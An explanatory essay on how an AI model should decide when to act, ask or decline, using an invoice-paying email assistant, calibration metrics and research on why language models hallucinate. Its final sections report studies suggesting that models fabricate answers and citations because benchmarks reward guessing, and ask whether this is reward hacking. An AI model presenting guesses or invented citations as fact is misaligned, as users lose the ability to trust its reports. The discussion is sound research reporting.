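Few checks are conclusive. Graves, in *Discussion*, extended Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain, so a free but imperfect check still does no harm on average, though it may not help. Suppose the assistant writes to the supplier's usual address for confirmation. Both the real supplier and a criminal who had taken over the mailbox would say yes, while a forger using a lookalike address would never see the question. A "yes" therefore rules out the forger and raises the probability of "genuine" from 89% to 91%, still below the 99% needed to act. Because the assistant declines whatever the answer is, the value of the information is zero, even though it reduces the assistant's uncertainty.

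Reducing uncertainty is therefore an incomplete goal for an agent that asks questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, but also requires that the answer improve what the agent does next, a condition the confirmation email would fail.

The phone call may also give a wrong answer. Suppose the person who answers confirms one fraudulent request in twenty without looking it up. A "yes" then raises the probability that the request is genuine to 99.4%, which is enough to pay, but the net value of calling falls from $79 to $25. If that person confirmed one fraudulent request in ten, a "yes" would raise the probability to only 98.8%, and the call would be worthless.

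An assistant with several possible questions can calculate the net value of each, ask the best one, update, and repeat until none is worth its cost. This method can stop too soon because it misses questions that are useful only together. Suppose the assistant can check the account holder's name with the bank and ask the buyer who placed the order about the change. Each check costs $5, passes every genuine request, and independently lets through one fraud in five. Passing one check raises the probability that the request is genuine to only 97.6%, which wouldn't change the decision, so either check alone is worthless. Passing both raises it to 99.5%. The pair has a net value of about $37 if the assistant does the second check only when the request passes the first.

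An agent that looks only one question ahead would run neither check and would decline to answer. The method of Dong and colleagues looks one question ahead. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend such approximations where speed matters, and they list looking several steps ahead through many combinations as an open problem. For an assistant with only a few checks, the simple remedy is to evaluate pairs of checks as well as single ones.

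Tang and colleagues found the same dependence between facts in their planning tasks, where they could calculate the value of each missing fact. In a ride-sharing task, knowing that rides were limited to 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that otherwise knew only the records. Once the agent knew the other hidden facts, not knowing the limit could lower its score by 0.141 on the scale from 0 to 1. The value of knowing when one vehicle had to return fell instead, from 0.353 when the agent had only the records to 0.007 when it knew the other hidden facts.

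They also paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. Before submitting a plan, the three models that asked questions regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not. On most of the large tasks, the models showed no clear preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per large task but learned only 37% of these facts, so its main problem was choosing which questions to ask.

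Dong and colleagues tested their rule for when to stop asking questions on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The language model estimated its own beliefs and the likely answers, and the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. In a set of games that mixed animals and diseases, the rule scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. If the model's estimates were accurate, the rule should never do worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Unless the shortfall was due to chance, it suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. An agent should therefore be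 sceptical of small predicted gains when the penalty for asking is high.

### What refusing costs

Declining costs nothing in the table, but it earns $79 less per invoice than calling, or $79,000 less over a thousand similar emails. It can also do direct harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of a treatment as the difference between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease. Similarly, G should be the difference between paying and not paying a genuine invoice. If not paying would bring a $500 late fee, G is $600 and the threshold falls to 94%. Declining then costs $446 on average, which is still better than paying at once, at $987, but much worse than calling.

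*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a system as inadequate for practical use if it answers almost everything but does so inaccurately, or if it answers almost nothing. The paper also says that a system choosing between two answers should never refuse if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error. Guessing is better in that case because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

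An agent should decline when acting has a negative expected value and no available check is worth its cost. If the supplier's number no longer works and the assistant has no other useful check, it should decline even at 98% confidence, because paying would lose $102 on average. The same holds when the uncertainty is aleatoric, because there is nothing to look up. Passing the invoice to a colleague is another check rather than a refusal, and it has its own cost and error rate.

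An agent may also have reason to decline when it can't trust its probability. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence doesn't clearly favor one answer, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. If an invoice asked for payment in a cryptocurrency the company had never used, likelihoods estimated from old bank transfers might still give a probability of 99.5%, but the assistant would have little reason to rely on it.

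### Disputed costs, rare disasters and unstated thresholds

Rough estimates of the costs are often enough to choose an action, even when nobody knows the costs precisely. At 89%, paying at once beats declining only if a fraud costs less than $829, and beats calling only if it costs less than $93. People who disagree about whether the loss would be $5,000 or $50,000 can still agree to call. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to uncertain costs, as with other unknowns, and learning from feedback.

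Sometimes the harm from an error and the harm from a refusal can't be measured in the same unit, as when an error injures someone and a refusal wastes an hour. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives that don't require assigning a loss to refusal. An agent can set a maximum *selective risk*, which in the simplest case is the share of its answers that are wrong, and then maximize its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers. Or it can set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, a threshold on the expected loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly limits the rates of refusal instead of assigning losses to errors.

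These targets can allow the email assistant to make payments it should decline. Suppose the company allows 1% of its payments to be fraudulent. If most invoices are 99.9% likely to be genuine, the assistant can also pay some that are only 97% likely to be genuine and keep the expected fraud rate below 1%, even though each of those payments has a negative expected value. When the company can estimate the cost of a fraudulent payment, that cost is therefore a better basis for the decision than a target error rate.

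All these thresholds also depend on how well calibrated the probabilities are. If the assistant gives invoices a 99.5% chance of being genuine but only 95% of them are, each payment loses $405 on average. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when confidence is an inexact estimate, and prefer to choose the threshold from the system's actual error rates.

People who agree on the facts may also disagree about values. Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula includes a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Under this formula, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the weight needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. This makes the disagreement explicit, but it doesn't determine whose weight should count when one person decides and another bears the harm.

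Another objection is that rare catastrophes can dominate the sum. Suppose paying an invoice has a tiny chance of costing the company $5 million. Even after a phone call has confirmed the invoice, a chance above 1 in 50,000 would outweigh the $100 gain, and the company can't tell from its records whether the true chance is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500,000. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard reason for including such outcomes anyway, which is that an adequate rule must count every possible outcome of an act in proportion to its probability. A disaster that is bad enough and likely enough should therefore determine the choice.

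Considering only the worst case is simpler, but it leads to unnecessary calls. Under *minimax regret*, an agent chooses the action that can fall least far short of the best available one. Paying can fall short by $10,000, declining by $100 and calling by only $10, so the assistant would call to check every request. It would call even when a request is 99.99% likely to be genuine and paying at once is worth $9 more, or 1% likely to be genuine and declining is worth $9 more. Tiny, invented probabilities remain a problem, and changing the stakes is often better than arguing about the number. If the only account the assistant can access never holds more than $20,000, no single payment can lose more than that.

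Finally, users seldom state how confident an agent must be before it acts. Few business owners would ask for payments to be made at 99% confidence, and any single threshold would be wrong for most invoices because the right one depends on the amount. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, agents that stopped asking questions at a fixed confidence level needed a different level for each task and each penalty for asking. Their own method avoided this tuning, but only because they had specified the value of a correct answer and the penalty for each question.

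A real assistant needs a source for those figures. Papamarkou and colleagues propose simple user controls that hide the calculations, such as a confidence threshold or a scale for costs. The scale is more useful for the email assistant because it lets the assistant work out a threshold for each payment. The owner can say what an interruption costs and which payments the bank can reverse, and the assistant can take the amount from the invoice.

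## Testing whether stated probabilities are calibrated

The 99% threshold protects the company only if about 99% of the emails the assistant rates at 99% turn out to be genuine. To check this, the company has the assistant log its probability for each email before anyone knows whether the email is genuine, and nobody edits the entry afterwards. Once someone has established whether enough of the logged emails were genuine, the company groups those emails by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share that were genuine.

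The company has to check some emails that the assistant rated with high confidence. If staff phone suppliers only about doubtful emails, the company can't tell from the log how often the confident ratings were wrong.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, likewise records each agent's probabilities for questions on prediction markets and scores them once the questions resolve. Answers to factual questions can be scored immediately because the tester already knows the correct answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a calibration test needs only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer. Most language model benchmarks already supply both, yet researchers who don't specialize in calibration regularly introduce models without running the test.

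### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose the log holds 200 emails with these invented results.

| Stated probability of "genuine" | Emails | Genuine | Share genuine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 points |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 90% lies well below the diagonal because the assistant was overconfident about those emails, and the point for 60% lies well above it because the assistant was underconfident.

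The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |share true in group k − average stated probability in group k|,

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k and N is the total. For the table it is 0.125. The groups, usually called bins, are the tester's choice, and the result depends on them. If the tester puts 60% with 70% and 80% with 90%, the ECE falls to 0.075, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With all 200 emails in one bin it falls to 0.025.

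Merging bins can hide miscalibration, since it can only lower the ECE or leave it unchanged. But narrow bins hold few forecasts, so chance creates gaps even when an assistant is perfectly calibrated. If every bin held a single email, a perfectly calibrated assistant that always said 90% would have a gap of 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 the rest of the time, for an ECE of 0.18. Even with 50 emails per bin, as in the table, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance.

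The number of bins can change the ECE substantially. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) collected 257 language-model forecasts of whether share prices would rise. Their ECE was 0.079 with five bins, 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with fifteen. The average forecast, 49.1%, was close to the 50.6% of cases in which the price rose, but when the forecast was 55–65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. However, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, found that the ranking of calibration methods stayed the same across bin counts.

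Language models often state their confidence using only a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most stated confidences fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100, and moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2 by about 13%. The simplest fix is to give each stated value its own bin. When the values are spread out, bins with equal numbers of forecasts have lower bias than bins of equal width, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025).

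Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, test calibration without grouping forecasts into bins. They sort the forecasts by stated probability, multiply each forecast's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the probability) by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the forecaster is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If it is overconfident around some probability, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, which makes their average product positive. The method can still miss errors that swing back and forth between nearly identical probabilities. If the forecaster uses a continuous range of probabilities, no method can rule out such errors, even with any number of outcomes, unless the tester assumes something about how smoothly the errors vary.

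### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A forecaster can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) without reporting what it knows about each case. If 90% of emails are genuine, an assistant that gives every email a 90% chance of being genuine has an ECE of zero. Testers therefore also use a *proper scoring rule*, which scores probabilities so that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating what it believes.

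The most common one is the *Brier score*, which averages the squared-distance penalty used earlier to compare beliefs. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the assistant believes an email is genuine with probability q but reports p. Weighting the two possible penalties by their probabilities gives an expected score of

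q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. An assistant therefore does best only by reporting its actual belief, and misstating that belief by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. If the penalty were the distance |p − y| instead of its square, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), and an assistant that believed 60% would do best by reporting 100%.

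The *logarithmic score*, which is also proper, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains it through multiplication: if the events are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole record, and adding the logarithms ranks forecasters in the same order. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. An assistant that gives a 99% probability that a forged email is genuine gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty hardly changes, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite.

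### Calibration is not enough

Suppose 90 of 100 emails are genuine. Forecaster A gives every email a 90% chance of being genuine. Forecaster B gives 80 emails a 100% chance, and all 80 are genuine. B gives the other 20 a 50% chance, and 10 of them are genuine. The last row of the table uses the earlier stakes: $100 gained from a genuine invoice, $10,000 lost to a fraudster, and $10 for a phone call that establishes whether an invoice is genuine.

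| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Value of the best decisions | $8,000 | $8,800 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but A's probabilities don't distinguish the emails that need a call from those that don't, so the company has to call about all 100. With B's probabilities, it can pay 80 immediately and call only about the other 20.

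The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For a forecaster that uses a limited set of values, the Brier score equals

reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or *base rate*. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. For both A and B, reliability is 0 and uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A has only one group, so its resolution is 0. B's resolution is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04, which accounts for its better score.

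Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more practical meaning. Replace each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. Reliability is how much this correction improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts are than always quoting the base rate. In the table of 200 emails, the Brier score is 0.215, and correction would lower it to about 0.193. Always saying 72.5%, the base rate there, would score 0.199, so the uncorrected assistant does worse than a constant. (If the tester bins a continuous range of forecasts, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly.)

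Brier scores are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on how uncertain the outcomes are. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities still has an expected score of 0.25 on events that are 50% likely, while a forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can expect 0.09 by always quoting a base rate of 90%.

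*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of genuine emails accepted against the share of frauds accepted as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine email has a higher rating than a randomly chosen fraud, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 0.94. Aggarwal's share-price forecasts scored 0.346, which is worse than guessing, because the models usually gave the higher probability to the wrong event.

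AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If B gave 51% and 50% instead of 100% and 50%, its AUC would still be 0.94, but the company could no longer use its probabilities to decide which invoices to pay.

For an agent that can decline, the tester also reports coverage (how often it acts) and selective risk (how often those actions are wrong). With a 99% threshold and no phone calls, B pays 80% of the invoices with a selective risk of zero. If it paid them all, the risk would be 10%. A can't get its risk below 10% by declining some invoices, because it has no basis for choosing which ones to decline. Neither figure means much without the other. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 trivia questions to a language model and released only answers with a calibrated probability above 85%. Only two answers met that threshold,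 and both were correct.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance regularly happen 75% of the time, the tester can correct 90% to 75%. *Temperature scaling* corrects the whole range of probabilities by raising the odds to the power 1/T, where the tester fits the temperature T to past outcomes. With T = 2, a stated 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays the same. This resembles the tempering of likelihoods described earlier, but it acts on the final odds, and outcomes determine the power.

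*Logistic scaling*, or Platt scaling, also multiplies the odds by a constant:

new odds = eᵇ × (old odds)ᵃ.

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The constant b helps the email assistant because a wrong prior multiplies the odds of every email by the same factor, and b can cancel that factor. Neither method could correct the assistant in the table of 200 emails, because its errors change direction from one level to the next.

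As long as a is positive, these corrections don't change the order of the forecasts, so they improve calibration without improving discrimination. Terven and colleagues fitted a logistic correction to 500 questions and tested it on other questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUC stayed at 0.779. No correction of this kind could turn A into B, because nothing in A's log distinguishes the 80 safe emails from the 20 doubtful ones.

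### How many outcomes a test needs

A small test can misjudge how well calibrated a forecaster is, in either direction. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with Covid-19 will deteriorate. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated. With 100 patients per test, the observed frequency of deterioration among patients rated at 90% ranged from about 60% to 100% across tests.

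Common rules of thumb are to use at least 100 cases in which the event happens and 100 in which it doesn't, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. At a fraud rate of 10%, the company would need about 1,000 requests to see 100 frauds. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the model's expected performance and the precision required. For the Covid-19 model this came to 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate.

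They also advise that the curve should at least be precise near the thresholds that matter for decisions. This is hard to achieve when the threshold is 99%. Suppose the assistant pays 300 invoices rated above 99%, and every one is genuine. Even if 1% of such invoices were fraudulent, this would still happen about 5% of the time. The log can therefore reveal gross overconfidence with far fewer invoices than it would take to confirm that a stated probability of 99.5% is accurate.

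### How a good result can mislead

Conditions may change after the test. Suppose criminals obtain a list of the company's suppliers and the share of requests that are fraudulent rises from 10% to 30%, while the clues remain as informative as before. An email that the assistant rates at 99% is now only 96% likely to be genuine, so the assistant will make payments that it should decline.

Terven and colleagues found a much larger failure when they applied their correction to a different set of questions without refitting it. Of the answers released because their corrected probability was above 65%, 23.0% were wrong on the original set and 63.2% on the new one. The true error rates are probably lower, because a partial human review found that the automatic grading had rejected some correct answers in both sets. Temperature scaling doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature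 Scaling* (2026) found that it removed only part of a language model's overconfidence on data unlike the model's training data.

Errors in different subgroups can also cancel. Forecaster A's 90% is right on average, but it is too low for the 80 emails that are all genuine and far too high for the 20 that are half fraudulent. If those 20 all came from foreign suppliers, A would be overconfident about foreign suppliers despite being perfectly calibrated overall. Language models can also be overconfident on particular kinds of question. On the culturally specific questions in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

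The remedy is to require calibration within each group as well as overall, which researchers call *multicalibration*. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medical questions are one of the groups, a user can trust the probabilities on average across those questions. The guarantee covers only the groups that someone listed, and each added group leaves fewer outcomes for testing the others unless the groups overlap.

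Averages also hide rare errors made with high confidence. Suppose the assistant rates 100 of 10,000 emails as 99.99% likely to be genuine, and five of them are fraudulent. These 100 emails add only about 0.0005 to both the ECE and the Brier score, but the five frauds cost $50,000. Constant overconfidence can also look harmless when most emails are genuine. If the assistant rates every email at 99% and 97% are genuine, its ECE is only 0.02, but paying at once loses $203 per email on average. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE in this way. The company should examine every confident error individually and calculate what the assistant's decisions would have cost.

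### Why a coherent agent still needs the test

An agent that obeys the rules of probability and updates by Bayes' rule still needs to be tested for calibration, even though it is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that such an agent must have this certainty. In Dawid's setup, a forecaster states a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. Suppose we select an endless series of days by any rule that uses only information available when the forecaster speaks, such as "every day with a forecast near 30%". The forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, over those days, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain will shrink to zero.

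In the proof, each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero given everything known the day before, since otherwise the forecast would have been different. The errors therefore behave like winnings in a long series of fair bets with limited stakes, and their average tends to zero.

The certainty holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities, which may have little to do with the weather. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that every prior is miscalibrated in some possible world. His proof constructs a world where the chance of rain depends on the forecast and differs from it. Fraudsters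 who study the assistant and adapt to its ratings could make those ratings miscalibrated in a similar way.

Dawid shows that a forecaster who expects to be calibrated will in fact be calibrated if its hypotheses include the process that generates the data and, roughly speaking, the data can identify that process. The assistant that had never heard of hijacked mailboxes does not meet this condition.

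The theorem also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. An assistant that is unsure of the fraud rate and never learns any outcomes doesn't meet that condition, because if its estimate of the rate is wrong, its ratings will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

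Dawid was troubled by his result that a coherent forecaster gives probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run, because it means no record of failure can lead the forecaster to recalibrate. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system's, and change them when they conflict with outcomes, even though this is incoherent. Recalibrating an email assistant is easier, because its engineers can apply a correction from outside. But Dawid warns that corrected forecasts aren't guaranteed to be better, so the company has to keep logging outcomes after each correction.

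## Why language models present guesses as facts

The company can correct its email assistant's probabilities because the assistant states them. A language model asked for someone's birthday usually just gives a date, which reads the same whether the model learned it or made it up. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang offered an explanation in the September 2025 OpenAI paper that uses Kalai's birthday as an example. In *pretraining*, a model becomes a *base model* by learning to imitate a huge collection of text. The researchers prove that a base model will write falsehoods even if the text contains none. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant, and the researchers argue that the usual tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature* in 2026,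 adds an experiment.

### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them

If a model never wrote falsehoods, it would have to give every false statement almost no probability, and anyone could then use its probabilities to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers turn this idea into an inequality. They divide the plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E, and use the model as a classifier. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are random members of E. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. For any base model,

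error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the probability that the model writes a member of E.

The short form of this result, that a model errs at least about twice as often as it misclassifies, leaves out the last two terms. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, which have one correct date each and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text.

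The proof starts from the fact that twice the misclassification rate equals the share of valid text the classifier rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is, to within δ, the probability that the model writes something the classifier rejects, which is either an error or a valid statement. Rejected valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

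Suppose a model knows nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, and is wrong half the time. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The inequality then implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, which is almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

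Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimizes a loss that falls when the model gives more probability to the training text. If the model wrote the accepted statements too often or too rarely overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the loss. After pretraining, a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

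### Facts that appear only once

The inequality matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples because the same rules apply to millions of words, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it work out another. The researchers represent such facts by assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

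They estimate the resulting errors using the *singleton rate*, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains ten statements about birthdays: four about one person, four about another, and one each about two more people. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so Turing's method gives a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

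With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to every question, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, the researchers expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter unless the collection is very large. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

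The model may have memorized the singletons and get them right. They are useful only because they show how many other facts the training data lack. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the theorem from the fact that the training data contain no information about the missing answers. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were chosen after training, when the model's guesses are already fixed. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that memorizes everything it has seen and guesses about the rest, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. The theorem therefore can't be made much stronger for facts of this kind, though real facts often have some pattern that a model could use.

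### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the missing birthdays. However, most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is always better than abstaining, even if the guess is a random date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's results, and the other rows are calculated from them by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer.

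| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Not attempted | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. A developer who wants to lead the rankings would choose it.

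OpenAI's researchers found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing a fabrication. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main rankings reward guesses. Human ratings may create a similar incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and the programs trained on their ratings then give such answers higher scores during a model's post-training.

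### Open rubrics

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" could earn 0, and an error could lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

Under an *open rubric*, the tester tells the model the penalty for errors. Under a *closed rubric*, the tester may subtract points for errors without telling the model, which then has to guess how cautious to be. A model tuned for one hidden penalty will do badly under another, so developers would have to agree on a single correct penalty. With an open rubric, one model can do well at every penalty by adjusting when it abstains. This is called *behavioral calibration*, and a tester can check it by comparing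 right and wrong answers across confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes an Anthropic evaluation that already subtracts a point for each error. This penalty still encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, a threshold that is too low for questions such as an elevator's weight limit.

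The experiment tests whether an open rubric would reward a remedy that lowers accuracy scores. The remedy is to get two answers from a model, have it check whether they agree, and replace them with "I don't know" if they don't. The researchers asked each of four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists the models as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

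Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Two independent answers are both right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% of the time, and different 48% of the time. If the model abstains when the two differ, its accuracy falls from 60% to 36%. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and abstaining scores 0, its expected score rises from −0.6 to −0.12.

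The real models showed the same pattern. Horokh and Rizzo report that the remedy lowered both hallucination and accuracy, so it looked harmful under ordinary scoring but raised scores under the open rubric. All four models also abstained more often when the prompt said that abstaining would earn partial credit, so current models can respond to stated stakes to some extent. But the experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show that developers would train more cautious models if the main benchmarks adopted open rubrics.

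### Whether scoring is really the cause

Models may also guess for reasons unrelated to test scores. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that the OpenAI analysis names both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tested twelve versions of openly available models, from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

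These results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect, but a second analysis with three more models had an 83% chance and didn't find it either. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent citations simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

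A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the guessing either. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten small language models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention. The difference distinguished the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, but favored answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. They traced the decision to typically about 5% of each model's components. Those that promote answering act early, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The models therefore had some information about what they couldn't answer but didn't fully use it. One would expect this if training rewarded guessing, but the study didn't test the cause.

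### What better scoring would leave unsolved

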